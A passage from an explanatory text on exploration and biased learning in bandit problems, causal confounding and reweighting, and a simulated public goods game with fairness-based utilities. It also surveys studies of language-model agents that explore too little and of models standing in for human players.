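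Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. The effect biases learners against risky options, because a bad payoff can drive them away from a risky option but not from one that always pays 5. It also biases them against new options, which may look worse at first than they are. Denrell and March offer it as an alternative explanation for why people and organisations seem to avoid risk. The learners above care only about their average payoff, but an observer who saw most of them settle on B might conclude that they disliked risk.

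Slower learning reduces the effect. Suppose a learner starts with an estimate of 5 for A and moves it only a tenth of the way towards each new result. Three zeros in a row are then needed to push the estimate below 4, so only one learner in eight gives up on A within three tries, compared with five in eight of the greedy learners. Slow learners will still give up eventually, because a long enough run of zeros will come.

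Denrell and March point out that slow learners also stay longer with options that really are bad. If A paid 10 only 30 per cent of the time, it would be worth 3 on average and the learner should leave it. After three tries, 66 per cent of the slow learners would still be playing A, compared with 15 per cent of the greedy ones.

### Why the averages come out too low

The same mechanism distorts the estimates. Suppose each learner tries A and B once, then tries whichever looks better once more. Four typical learners would get these results from A: 10 then 10, 10 then 0, 0, and 0. Their estimates of A are 10, 5, 0 and 0, which average 3.75, below A's true average of 5. The estimates are too low on average because only learners who overestimated A try it again and can correct their error.

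Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that this holds very generally. If $\bar X_k$ is the average result recorded for option $k$ and $\mu_k$ is its true mean, then

$$E[\bar X_k] \le \mu_k \quad \text{for every option } k$$

whenever the rule for choosing options meets two conditions. One is that success never counts against an option: if the learner would pick it with a low average, it would also pick it with a higher average from the same number of tries. The other is that when the learner passes over an option, that option's past results don't affect which of the others it picks. With only two options, the condition about success is enough. The average is exactly right only if the number of times the learner tries an option doesn't depend on that option's results.

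In a small case the bias has a simple formula. Let two options pay 1 with probability $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and otherwise 0. The learner tries each once, then tries the better one again, and picks option 1 if they tie. The average for option 1 is then too low by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\,\mu_2$$

If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, the learner's average for option 1 is 0.45 instead of 0.5. The bias disappears if option 1 always pays the same, because a single result then equals its true average. The bias also disappears if option 2 never pays, because the learner then doesn't abandon option 1 after a bad first result.

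The theorem is compatible with the winner's curse, the tendency of the best-looking option to be worse than it looks. The option ahead in a particular run has probably been lucky, even though the estimate for any given option is too low when averaged over all runs. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the hot stove effect to learners that try a seemingly inferior option less often without abandoning it completely.

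Pooling the records removes the bias. The four learners above tried A six times and received 30 in total, which gives the correct average of 5. The error came from counting each learner's average equally, even though those with low averages had tried A fewer times. A single network trained on everyone's bandit results would therefore avoid the bias. If each agent instead retrained a network on its own experiences, many would act on estimates that are too low.

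### What random choices repair, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to choose at random in a fixed share of rounds, usually written $\epsilon$, and greedily in the rest. With two options and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the learner tries each option in at least 5 per cent of rounds. If A gives 0 on the first try, the learner tries it again after about 20 rounds, and with enough tries its average for A approaches 5.

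Nie and colleagues simulated this with two options whose results had means of 1 and 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1. After 16 rounds, the recorded averages were too low by 0.32 under the greedy rule and by 0.25 when 10 per cent of choices were random. The greedy averages were still 0.2 too low after 1,000 rounds, whereas random choices bring the bias close to zero in the long run.

In the example with A and B, the learner with 10 per cent random choices eventually plays A 95 per cent of the time and averages 4.95 per round. Greedy learners average about 4.25 in the long run, because three quarters of them are stuck at 4. The random choices lower the average by only 0.05 per round, but this loss continues for as long as the learner keeps making them. The size of the loss also depends on how bad the worse option is. If B had a payoff of −100 instead of 4, the learner would lose more in the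 5 per cent of rounds when it plays B than it gains in the rounds when it plays A.

Better rules explore more where the learner knows less. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus to each option's average and shrinks the bonus as the learner tries that option more often. Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each option from the learner's current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. Both rules choose well in ordinary bandit problems. But they also meet the conditions of the theorem, so their recorded averages are still too low, and a learner can find the best option while estimating the others poorly.

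Someone who wants accurate estimates can collect a second result each time they choose an action and use it only for estimation. This removes the bias, but the estimates then use only half the data.

### A casino where two sound averages mislead

Choosing at random solves the problem of the abandoned option and, as explained earlier, removes confounding, but an agent may still be able to do better. The casino with the paired slot machines comes from *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015). The table shows how often each machine pays out in four equally common situations. Bold figures mark the machine that gamblers play by habit in each situation.

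| | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | **10%** | 50% | 40% | **20%** |
| Machine 2 | 50% | **10%** | **20%** | 40% |

The table accounts for both win rates from the first section. For each machine, the bold figures average 15 per cent, the rate at which habitual players win, and the whole row averages 30 per cent, the rate an inspector finds by assigning gamblers to machines at random.

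Neither figure favours a machine, but together they contain the answer. Among the people whom the inspector sends to machine 1, half were about to play it anyway, and they win 15 per cent of the time. The others were about to play machine 2. If they win a share $x$ of the time, then

$$0.30 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.15) + \tfrac{1}{2}x \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 0.45$$

This is the 45 per cent that a gambler wins by switching machines. No one could win more, even with full knowledge of the lights and the drinking, because in every column the better machine is the one the gambler wasn't going to play.

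With the intended action $x$ as part of the observation, the rule for choosing becomes

$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a E[U \mid x, \mathrm{do}(a)]$$

Bareinboim and colleagues tested it over 1,000 rounds and measured regret, the total shortfall compared with a player who sees the hidden variables. Ordinary Thompson sampling had a regret of 150, the same as choosing by coin flip, which loses 0.15 per round. With the intended action as an input, regret fell to 11. It fell to 0.9 in a third version that also used records of habitual play as its starting estimates for following the intention, and so mainly had to learn the results of going against the intention.

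The problem doesn't depend on the two machines being tied, as they are in the casino example. With a second set of payout rates, habitual players win 40 per cent of the time on machine 1 and 15 per cent on machine 2, while random assignment gives 35 and 37.5 per cent. Someone using the records would always play machine 1, and someone using the trial would always play machine 2. The best policy is again to switch, which wins 60 per cent of the time for those inclined towards machine 1 and 30 per cent for the others.

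The rule helps only if something outside the recorded observation influences the intention. This may be true of a person's hunch. The rule doesn't help a trained network whose only input is the recorded observation, because the network computes its intention from that observation. In later work on causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues extend the rule to decisions over many steps.

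### Reweighting old records

Running a new trial is often expensive, and old records are plentiful. Inverse propensity scoring tries to correct such records by giving more weight to actions that were unlikely in the circumstances. If $p(a_i \mid o_i)$ is the probability of the action in record $i$, the estimated value of action $a$ over $n$ records is

$$\hat V(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,a_i = a} \frac{U_i}{p(a_i \mid o_i)}$$

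The insider from the first section sees $h$ and picks A in 90 per cent of cases when $h = 1$ and in 10 per cent otherwise. In 1,000 records, 300 with $h = 1$, the insider picks A 270 times when it pays 10 and 70 times when it pays nothing. If the records include $h$, we can divide each payment of 10 by 0.9, which gives the correct estimate, $270 \times 10 / 0.9 / 1000 = 3$.

If $h$ is missing, we can calculate only that the insider picks A 34 per cent of the time. Dividing by 0.34 gives every choice of A the same weight, so the estimate is 7.9, the same wrong answer as the plain average.

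Even complete records may not be enough, because the method needs every action to have had some chance of being chosen in every situation. Sober gamblers never play machine 2 when the lights are off, so that action has zero probability and there is no result to reweight. Its estimates can also be very noisy, because a few unlikely actions get large weights. When Nie and colleagues applied the method to data with 10 per cent random choices, it removed the bias, but its mean squared error was between 2.4 and 4 times that of the uncorrected averages.

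One advantage of exploring at random is that the learner can record the probability of each action when it chooses. These probabilities change as it learns, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the final analysis has to account for the changes.

Old records can also improve a bandit learner's initial estimates, but they can mislead it too. *Combining Offline Causal Inference and Online Bandit Learning for Data Driven Decision* (2020) reports experiments in which a UCB learner used reweighted records. Regret was lowest when the records included every confounder, but the learner did better without records that were badly misleading.

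### When passive records are enough

Kramár, Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) got useful advice from passive records without reweighting or random trials. For *Should I tear down this wall?*, they recorded about 200,000 episodes of each of two five-player grid games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody keeps a nearby water supply clean. In Harvest, they grow back only near other apples. The researchers trained networks to predict, from the current state of the game, how much more reward each player would collect.

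They then edited a snapshot of a game in progress. In Cleanup they could move a player or some waste, and in Harvest they could add or remove a wall. The network predicted every player's reward after each possible edit, although no recorded episode contained any such edit. The program then chose the edit with the best predicted result for the group, such as the highest total reward or the lowest inequality.

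For comparison, a benchmark ran the real game four times after each candidate edit and chose the edit with the best average result. On the 11 tasks where a well-chosen edit made a measurable difference, the networks achieved an average of 56 per cent of the benchmark's improvement over a random edit.

Kramár and colleagues explain that this could work because the network's input included the whole state of the game, except for the players' internal memory. What happened next depended almost entirely on that state. The average outcome in a recorded state is therefore also what would happen on average if somebody created that state on purpose. This would not be guaranteed for a network trained on the casino's habitual players without data on who was drunk.

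The edited states also had to resemble the recorded ones, and the results differ sharply on this point. One of the three network designs achieved between 92 and 137 per cent of the benchmark's improvement when it chose where to move players, who turn up all over the map anyway. When it chose where to add walls, it achieved only 20 to 33 per cent. Free-standing walls never occurred in the recordings, so the network had to guess. (It could exceed 100 per cent because four runs of a very random game are a rough guide, while the network had learned from thousands.)

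The players' policies were fixed throughout. If the players had kept learning after a wall came down, their behaviour could have changed in ways that the recordings didn't contain.

### How much exploration a saver needs

Most experiments on exploration measure how quickly a learner finds the best action. In Shi's model of a consumer learning to save, the amount of exploration also changed what the consumer learned to do. This is not a bandit problem, because what the consumer invests affects its income in the next period. In each period the consumer decides what share of its goods to consume, and random noise shifts that decision up or down. Shi compared three consumers that differed only in the size of this noise, which never fell to zero.

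In a test where income changed permanently, the consumer with the least exploration noise ended up consuming almost everything it had, while the one with the most invested almost everything. The one in between had the highest utility, learned fastest and came closest to the mathematically optimal policy of investing about 40 per cent of output. The consumer with the least noise also reacted later and more weakly than the others to a one-off windfall.

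Shi warns that these levels are relative, so a high level of exploration in this problem could be a low one in another. The comparison also uses only three consumers, whose networks started from random weights, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance. It isn't clear why too much noise should lead to so much investment. Still, the results suggest that exploration can affect more than the speed of learning.

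### Language models that stop looking

Language models now face the same choices when they act as agents, usually without retraining between rounds. The prompt lists the model's earlier choices and their outcomes, and the model writes its next choice.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave bandit problems to three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. With 10 options and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried 40 per cent of the options and the two larger ones tried 65 per cent. They mostly stopped trying new options after about 10 rounds. With 20 options, even the largest models tried only 45 per cent. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever option appeared most often in its history, even if its rewards were low.

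The researchers then asked the largest model to work out the UCB values itself before choosing. It identified the right option in 87 per cent of its written calculations. In those cases it chose that option only 21 per cent of the time, and chose the best of the options it had already tried 58 per cent of the time. Schmied and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing.

Gemma 2 is a small and now old model, but newer ones have shown similar behaviour. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had a model delegate arithmetic questions over fifty rounds to one of two partners, who answered correctly 60 and 50 per cent of the time. GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model all tended to pick one partner within a few rounds and stay with it, often the worse one. Some wrong choices are to be expected, since even after 25 tries of each, the worse partner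 would be ahead in about one run in five. The models' early commitment and failure to reconsider are harder to excuse.

The most detailed evidence comes from Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose which experiments to run in seven searches for better proteins, catalysts and other materials. The models mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of their written reasoning, but they chose experiments close to those already in their history and avoided those with the most uncertain results.

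Akke and colleagues think the models do try to explore but can't tell which experiments would be informative, because they keep returning to the results in the prompt. They disagree with the view that the models know what to do and fail to do it. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both accounts could be right. An instruction to explore might help a model that merely isn't trying, but not one that can't tell which experiments would be informative.

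| Remedy | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Try every action once before choosing freely | Schmied and colleagues | Largest improvement; the biggest model almost matched UCB |
| Further training on bandit rewards | Schmied and colleagues | The smallest model's coverage of the options rose by 12 per cent |
| The same training with a bonus for untried actions | Schmied and colleagues | Coverage rose from 50 to 70 per cent |
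| Training on examples of UCB's choices | Schmied and colleagues | Regret similar to UCB's |
| A prompt that asks for a balance of exploration and exploitation | Choi and colleagues | Often worse than choosing partners at random |
| A UCB-style algorithm that picks the partner | Choi and colleagues | More exploration and better task results |
| An instruction to explore | Akke and colleagues | No change in any measure of exploration |
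| A statistical tool that estimates uncertainty | Akke and colleagues | About half the gap to uncertainty-seeking statistical methods closed |
| The same tool, with past results removed from the prompt | Akke and colleagues | As much exploration as Thompson sampling; no clear change in performance |

Asking the models to explore did little in these tests. The remedies that worked either changed the models' training or let a simple algorithm decide what to try. Trying every option once worked, and the models chose well once they had a result for each, so their main weakness was gathering experience rather than using it.

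More exploration did not always improve results. Removing the history made the agents in the biochemical searches explore more, but their scores rose on some datasets and fell on others. Akke and colleagues suggest that staying close to known results may help where good candidates resemble each other. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) finds that training models to explore first does improve their performance on longer tasks set in simulated households, science experiments and crafting games.

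Language models also start with expectations that an ordinary bandit learner lacks. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) varied the names of the actions and found that models explored less when the names suggested which action was good. Exploring less improved their results when the names were accurate but severely harmed them when the names were misleading. A model that trusts a misleading name can make the hot stove mistake with an action it has never tried.

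## A simulated public goods game: learning a utility built on fairness and altruism

In the bandit problems, an outcome was the payoff of an action. Jäger and Reisinger gave their agents outcomes that also depend on what the other players earn, because people in public goods games often give up money to help the group. They wanted to know whether agents that learn from these outcomes behave like people in a laboratory.

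The simulation multiplies the common pot by 1.4. In a group of four, each unit that a player contributes therefore returns 0.35 to every member (the marginal per capita return). The contributor loses 0.65 and the other three gain 1.05 in total. A player who cares only about money contributes nothing, although each player would end with 28 units instead of 20 if everyone contributed everything.

### Four personal values in one formula

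Jäger and Reisinger built the utility from payoffs alone, so that modellers could reuse it in other simulations. In the formulas below, $p_s$ is the agent's own payoff and $p_o$ is the other agents' average payoff, both as a share of the highest possible payoff. $G$ is the Gini coefficient of all the payoffs. Each agent has four fixed values between 0 and 1.

| Value | What it sets | Term |
|---|---|---|
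| Self-interest, $si$ | The payoff the agent wants for itself | $C_{si} = \max(0,\ si - p_s)$ |
| Altruism, $al$ | The average payoff it wants for the others | $C_{al} = \max(0,\ al - p_o)$ |
| Conformity, $co$ | How close it wants the two payoffs to be | $C_{co} = \max\left(0,\ co - \frac{\min(p_s,\,p_o)}{\max(p_s,\,p_o)}\right)$ |
| Fairness, $fa$ | How much equality counts compared with its own payoff | $R = fa\,(1 - G) + (1 - fa)\,p_s$ |

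The utility subtracts the three costs from the reward $R$:

$$U = -10\,(C_{si} + C_{al} + C_{co}) + R$$

Self-interest, altruism and conformity are thresholds. An agent with an altruism of 0.5 wants the others to get half of the highest possible payoff, and gains nothing if they get more. The factor of 10 makes shortfalls matter much more than the reward, since even the largest possible reward, 1, makes up for a total shortfall of only 0.1.

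Suppose an agent has a conformity of 0.8 and all other values at 0, and the other three players in its group put in 10 on average. If the agent puts in nothing, it earns 30.5 and the others average 20.5. Their average divided by its payoff is 0.67, which is 0.13 below its threshold and brings a penalty of 1.28. Its reward is its payoff divided by 41, the highest possible payoff, which a player gets by keeping everything while the other three put in everything. The reward is therefore 0.74, and subtracting the penalty gives a utility of −0.53. If the agent puts in 5 instead, it earns 27.25 and the others average 22.25. The ratio rises to 0.82, so there is no penalty and the utility is 0.66.

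The agent receives only the final number, so it has to discover through random play that giving up 3.25 units made it better off.

### The experiment with people

Jäger and Reisinger tried to reproduce the behaviour that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) reported in *Are people conditionally cooperative?* Fischbacher's team recruited 44 non-economics students at the University of Zurich, put them in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. All of the students answered ten control questions correctly before they began, although researchers still dispute how much of the giving in such games is due to confusion.

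Each student chose a single contribution without knowing what the others would do. They also filled in a table with 21 entries, stating how much they would contribute if the others contributed 0 on average, 1 on average, and so on up to 20. The throw of a four-sided die then picked one member of each group, whose contribution was set by their table, while the other three contributed the single amounts they had chosen. Every table entry could therefore cost real money. Students earned about 21 dollars on average.

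The students played the game only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation or by encouraging others to give more later. A student who cared only about money would have written 21 zeros, and 13 of the 44 did so. Another 22 were conditional cooperators, who put in more when the others did. Four matched the others exactly, but most gave somewhat less. Six students had a "hump-shaped" table, roughly matching the others up to 10 tokens and then steadily reducing their contributions as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

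Later studies find the same broad types in different proportions. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, extended the method to other incentives and identified a quarter of participants as a distinct group of "strong" conditional cooperators. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) classified players in 134 Honduran villages by how they responded to one another over repeated rounds. About 48 per cent were conditional cooperators, close to the Zurich figure, but fewer than 9 per cent were free riders.

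### Three settings for three types

Jäger and Reisinger chose values for each type by what seemed reasonable and did not tune them to the data.

| Type | Students | Values of the simulated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 22 | Conformity 0.8 |
| Free rider | 13 | Self-interest 1 |
| Hump-shaped | 6 | Self-interest 0.5, altruism 0.5 |

All other values are 0, though the preprint only implies this for the conditional cooperators. After training, each agent answered the same question as the students, namely how much it would put in for each possible average.

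The simulation produced all three patterns. Contributions by the hump-shaped agents peaked at 10 units when the others averaged 10, as the students' did, and the conditional cooperators' largest contributions were also close to those in the experiment. Jäger and Reisinger compared the curves by eye and did not calculate how far apart they were.

Jäger and Reisinger copied the mix of types from the experiment, so it was not a result of the simulation. With self-interest fixed at 0.5, agents with an altruism of 0.4 were free riders, those with 0.5 had hump-shaped contributions and those with 0.6 were conditional cooperators. Jäger and Reisinger also showed that different parameter values can produce the same type. A person who matches what others give might want the others to do well or might dislike earning much more than they do. The contribution table alone does not show which motive the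 person has.

The multiplier differs too. Fischbacher and colleagues paid each member of a group of four 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot, which amounts to multiplying the pot by 1.6. The students therefore lost 0.6 tokens for each token they contributed, while the simulated agents lose 0.65. This difference has little effect on the simulated types, as the calculation below shows.

### What the average conceals

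Jäger and Reisinger argue that the neural network is "absolutely necessary" because the agents lack the information to calculate their utility. They give the Gini coefficient as an example. The agent saw the same average in both groups in the first section, but the coefficient was 0 in one and about 0.16 in the other.

For an agent with a fairness of 1, the reward is 1 in the equal group and 0.84 in the unequal one. The network learns the average outcome, so it predicts something between the two. That average depends on how contributions vary among players who act at random. If the trained players behave more alike than the random ones did, the real outcomes will be more equal than the network predicts.

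The factor of 10 keeps this uncertainty small compared with the costs. The gap of 0.16 between the two groups has the same effect as a shortfall of 0.016 in one cost term, which for self-interest is about two thirds of a unit of money. Even an agent that cares about fairness can therefore learn most of what matters from the average.

None of the three published types cares about fairness at all. With $fa = 0$, the Gini coefficient drops out of the formula and only the agent's own payoff and the others' average payoff remain. If the agent puts in $x$ and the others average $a$, these are, in a group of four,

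$$\text{own payoff} = 20 - 0.65x + 1.05a$$

$$\text{others' average payoff} = 20 + 0.35x + 0.05a$$

The agent chooses $x$ and sees $a$, so nothing that affects its outcome is hidden. This assumes that $a$ is the average for the current round, as in the experiment. If agents saw only the previous round's average, the current average would be a hidden variable.

The agent still has to learn its formula from examples, but the average outcome for each observation and action is now the outcome it will get. With averages rounded to whole units, it could store everything it needs in a table of $21 \times 21 = 441$ numbers. The comparison with the students therefore tests whether a network can learn a known function and whether that function was a good choice, but not whether a network can learn with missing information.

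### Recomputing the best contributions

Because nothing is hidden, anyone can calculate the best contribution for each type and compare it with the simulation. The calculation requires the group size and the highest possible payoff, which the preprint doesn't give. The natural assumptions are groups of four, as in the experiment, and a maximum payoff of 41.

The conforming type has to keep the others' payoff at 80 per cent of its own or more, and beyond that it keeps as much as possible. Apart from rounding, its best contribution is

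$$x = \max\left(0,\ \frac{0.79a - 4}{0.87}\right)$$

When the others contribute an average of 0, 10 and 20 units, the agent should contribute 0, 5 and 14 respectively. Like most of the students, it would be cooperating conditionally, with a bias towards its own interest. A multiplier of 1.6 would lower only the last contribution, to 13.

The mixed type does not fit. An agent of this type aims for at least 20.5 units, half of 41, both for itself and for the others on average. When the others contribute 5 each, they reach 20.25 without the agent's help, so one unit from the agent is enough. When they contribute 10 each, they reach 20.5 without help. The agent's best contributions are therefore 0, 1 and 0 when the others contribute an average of 0, 5 and 10, but Jäger and Reisinger report a peak of 10. Even with the experiment's multiplier, the best contribution never exceeds 3.

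A different group size would not produce that peak. Let $k$ be what a player receives from the pot for each unit that the others put in on average. The highest possible payoff is then $20 + 20k$. If the others put in 10 on average and the agent puts in nothing, the others earn $20 - 10 + 10k = 10 + 10k$ on average, which is half of the maximum. The agent earns more than they do, so both thresholds are met and it has no reason to contribute. This holds for every group size and multiplier.

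The peak does appear if the program divides payoffs by a different maximum, 48, which is 20 units kept plus 1.4 times 20. A free rider would earn close to this amount in a very large group where everyone else put in everything. The threshold is then half of 48, or 24, which is what every player earns when they all put in 10. If the others put in 10, they earn less than 24 when the agent puts in less than 10, and the agent earns less than 24 when it puts in more.

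| Others' average | Conforming type, group of 4, maximum 41 | Mixed type, group of 4, maximum 41 | Mixed type, group of 4, maximum 48 | Mixed type, group of 10, maximum 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 14 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

With a maximum of 48, the best contribution rises to 10 at the right place, but in a group of four it hardly falls afterwards. Each extra unit the other three contribute makes them only 0.05 better off on average, so they still need most of the agent's help. In a group of ten, the others gain 0.26 per extra unit, and the best contribution drops back to zero soon after the peak.

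These settings also fit the altruism test. In a group of ten with a maximum of 48, an agent with an altruism of 0.4 never contributes. An agent with 0.6 contributes 2, 10, 17 and 20 units when the others average 5, 10, 15 and 20, roughly matching them. This makes 48 a plausible guess, but only the original program could confirm it. Imperfectly trained networks could also have produced the hump.

Either way, the hump depends on the choice of maximum, which has nothing to do with altruism or self-interest. The same values of 0.5 and 0.5 describe a near free rider if the maximum is 41 and a hump-shaped contributor if it is 48. Group size also matters in the simulations in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (2026). There, a hump-shaped strategy benefits the individual in groups of intermediate size, and only if the return from the pot rises in a step instead of in proportion to contributions.

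### What stopping early does

Jäger and Reisinger stopped training when the network's predictions reached 99 per cent accuracy, because people have no exact idea of their own utility. Thresholds between 95 and 99.9 per cent gave similar results. They compared four conforming agents with agents trained by what they call "strict reinforcement learning". The strict learners behaved identically and contributed the smallest amount that met their need for conformity. The agents whose training stopped early differed from one another and tended to contribute a little more.

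The shape of the utility function explains this caution. When the others average 10, the conforming agent's best contribution is 5, and its utility falls much more steeply below that point than above it. Each unit above 5 lowers utility by about 0.016, while going from 4 to 3 lowers it by about 0.29. A network that has not finished training tends to smooth out this sharp change, which shifts its predicted maximum towards higher contributions.

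The remaining error is also large enough to make agents contribute different amounts. If accuracy means the share of variation explained, the standard regression score in the software used, a network at 99 per cent is typically off by about 0.05 in this situation. On the safe side of the cliff, three units of contribution are worth that much, so two agents with slightly different errors could easily choose 6 and 9.

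Random play adds more variation at the extremes. In a group of four, the three others average 2 or less in under 1 per cent of random rounds, and 18 or more equally rarely. Jäger and Reisinger point out that random decisions can in principle reach every state of this game, so it doesn't require the retraining that Sugarscape did. But the contribution table covers the rare averages as fully as the common ones, and each agent has to choose a contribution for the rare ones after seeing only a few examples.

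The comparison with reinforcement learning is less convincing. Jäger and Reisinger describe reinforcement learning as giving agents all possible information and the function they have to optimise. But ordinary reinforcement learners don't receive that function either, and many see only part of their situation. An agent that can calculate the exact effect of every action doesn't need to learn, because it only has to solve an optimisation problem.

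Their agents are one-step reinforcement learners. They differ from the strict learners because they stop training early and learn from separate experiences. A programmer could give any reinforcement learner both features. Reinforcement learning also doesn't require selfish agents. Bühren, Haarde and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences in the public goods game*, used it to simulate players whose utility includes social preferences and who vote on rules for punishment.

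It is also unclear whether separate experiences explain why people differ. The 22 conditional cooperators in Zurich may have had different values, and the simulation could reproduce their variety equally well by giving each agent a slightly different degree of conformity. Distinguishing the two explanations would take data on the same people before and after they gained new experience. Fischbacher and colleagues collected a little of this data by asking the students to fill in the table again after the experiment, and the answers were almost identical.

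### Choosing a method for a purpose

Whether a neural network is the right tool depends on the model's purpose. *Using Machine Learning for Agent Specifications in Agent-Based Models and Simulations* (2023) reviewed 71 articles in which machine learning shaped the behaviour of simulated agents. Reinforcement learning was the most common method, with 38 applications, followed by neural networks with 12. In most cases, the modellers wanted to make the agents' behaviour more accurate.

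The review recommends choosing a method based on the model's purpose. For models meant to predict, it recommends the most accurate method and suggests reinforcement learning. Models meant to explain should use a method people can inspect, such as a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of simple questions. Models meant as analogies, or loose ways of thinking about a problem, can use a neural network because it is easy to set up. The review puts Jäger's Schelling model in this last group.

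The public goods study is more ambitious. Jäger and Reisinger suggest that modellers could try different utility functions and see which ones reproduce observed behaviour, which is a form of explanation. By the review's standard, that calls for a transparent method. The recomputation illustrates why, since the formula makes it obvious that the peak depends on the maximum payoff, but this can't be seen from the trained networks. The review also notes that transparent methods are often about as accurate as opaque ones. In a game with 441 combinations of observation and action, a plain table would be no less accurate.

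Jäger and Reisinger defined their types after reading about the three patterns, so testing the model's predictions would require data that played no part in building it. A stronger test would keep the values fixed, change the multiplier or the group size, and compare the agents with new participants. Another test would be repeated play. If four conforming agents start by contributing everything and each then responds exactly to the previous round's average, their contributions fall from 20 to 14, 9, 4 and then 0. Fischbacher and colleagues proposed that giving declines in repeated games for the same reason, because conditional cooperators tend to give a little less than the others. But contributions in real groups fall more slowly, typically from about half of the endowment to about 15 per cent over ten rounds.

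### Learners that see only their neighbours

An agent in Jäger and Reisinger's game needs to know only one number. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies a harder case, in which the benefit agents produce is spread over a ring of 64 patches. The population has 448 cooperators, who give up some of their own payoff to produce a resource, and 192 defectors, who only consume it. These roles never change. Each agent learns whether to stay, move left or move right, using its own table of action values.

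An agent sees how rich and how crowded its own patch is, and how the two neighbouring patches compare. It does not see who is a cooperator or what happens further away. Its reward is its own payoff, which rises with the resource and falls with crowding.

The cooperators learned to move towards richer patches, and this made the population as a whole worse off. When only the cooperators learned, they gathered in dense clusters. The total benefit from the resource rose slightly, from 2,998 to 3,066, but the loss from crowding more than doubled, from 352 to 858. Total welfare fell from 2,199 under random movement to 1,759. Even the cooperators earned less on average than when they moved at random.

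The reason is that when an agent enters a crowded patch, its own reward reflects the crowding it experiences but not the crowding it adds for everyone else. Zhang and Zhao therefore penalized each agent during training for the crowding it caused others. When both groups learned at the same rate, the penalty raised welfare from 1,977 to 2,203, about the level of random movement. When only the cooperators learned, it recovered about 63 per cent of the loss. Like the altruism term in Jäger and Reisinger's utility, the penalty makes an agent's outcome depend on how others fare, but it is based on the direct harm from crowding, while the altruism term sets a target for average payoffs.

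What an agent learned also depended on who else was learning. When Zhang and Zhao took cooperators trained among randomly moving defectors and placed them among trained defectors, clustering nearly doubled and welfare fell from 1,759 to 883. Jäger and Reisinger's three types are largely protected from this problem, because the others can affect each type only through an average it sees.

The study also weakens the idea that separate experiences make agents different. In some runs, the clusters travelled around the ring together. Although left and right were equivalent and every agent had a private table, 96 per cent of the cooperators in those runs had learned to prefer the same direction. Their experiences were not independent, since each agent was part of the surroundings the others learned from. Further training could make this shared preference disappear or reverse, but welfare stayed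 below the level reached with random movement in all the longer runs.

### Language models in place of people

Jäger and Reisinger's agents start with no information about people, and the modeller has to supply their utility function. Some researchers now simulate participants with language models, which already contain a great deal of information about people, including descriptions of this game.

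Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models a version of the Zurich contribution table. The models stated how much they would contribute for each of eleven possible averages of the other players' contributions, between 0 and 20 tokens. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, raised its contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token in that average, about as much as human conditional cooperators. The smallest of the three models in this test raised it by only 0.12 to 0.23.

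Over ten rounds, human contributions in Teo's comparison data fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the same models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. A model can therefore fill in the table much as people do and still not act on it when the game repeats. The same could be true of Jäger and Reisinger's agents, because their match with people is also based on the table.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found the same pattern in a wider range of models. Of the eleven models with complete data, eight matched human contributions to within 10 percentage points in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven models contributed more in the last round than in the first, three contributed the same amount and one contributed less.

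Bin Tareaf also ran two much simpler kinds of agent in the same game. Over ten rounds, contributions from agents following a rule that imitates conditional cooperators fell from 48 to 7 per cent of the endowment, reproducing the human trend. Contributions from simple learners, which repeat whatever has paid off before, fell by only 3 percentage points. Learning from outcomes may be too slow to explain a decline that people show within minutes.

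The language models were also sensitive to details that should not matter. Describing a player's character in a table instead of a sentence raised one model's contributions by 21 percentage points. The option to punish others usually raises contributions among people, but it lowered them in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare.

A model's training can change how much it contributes. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds together. At the start of each round, every copy chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members could not.

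| Players | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, three settings | 9.3 to 12.6 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 |

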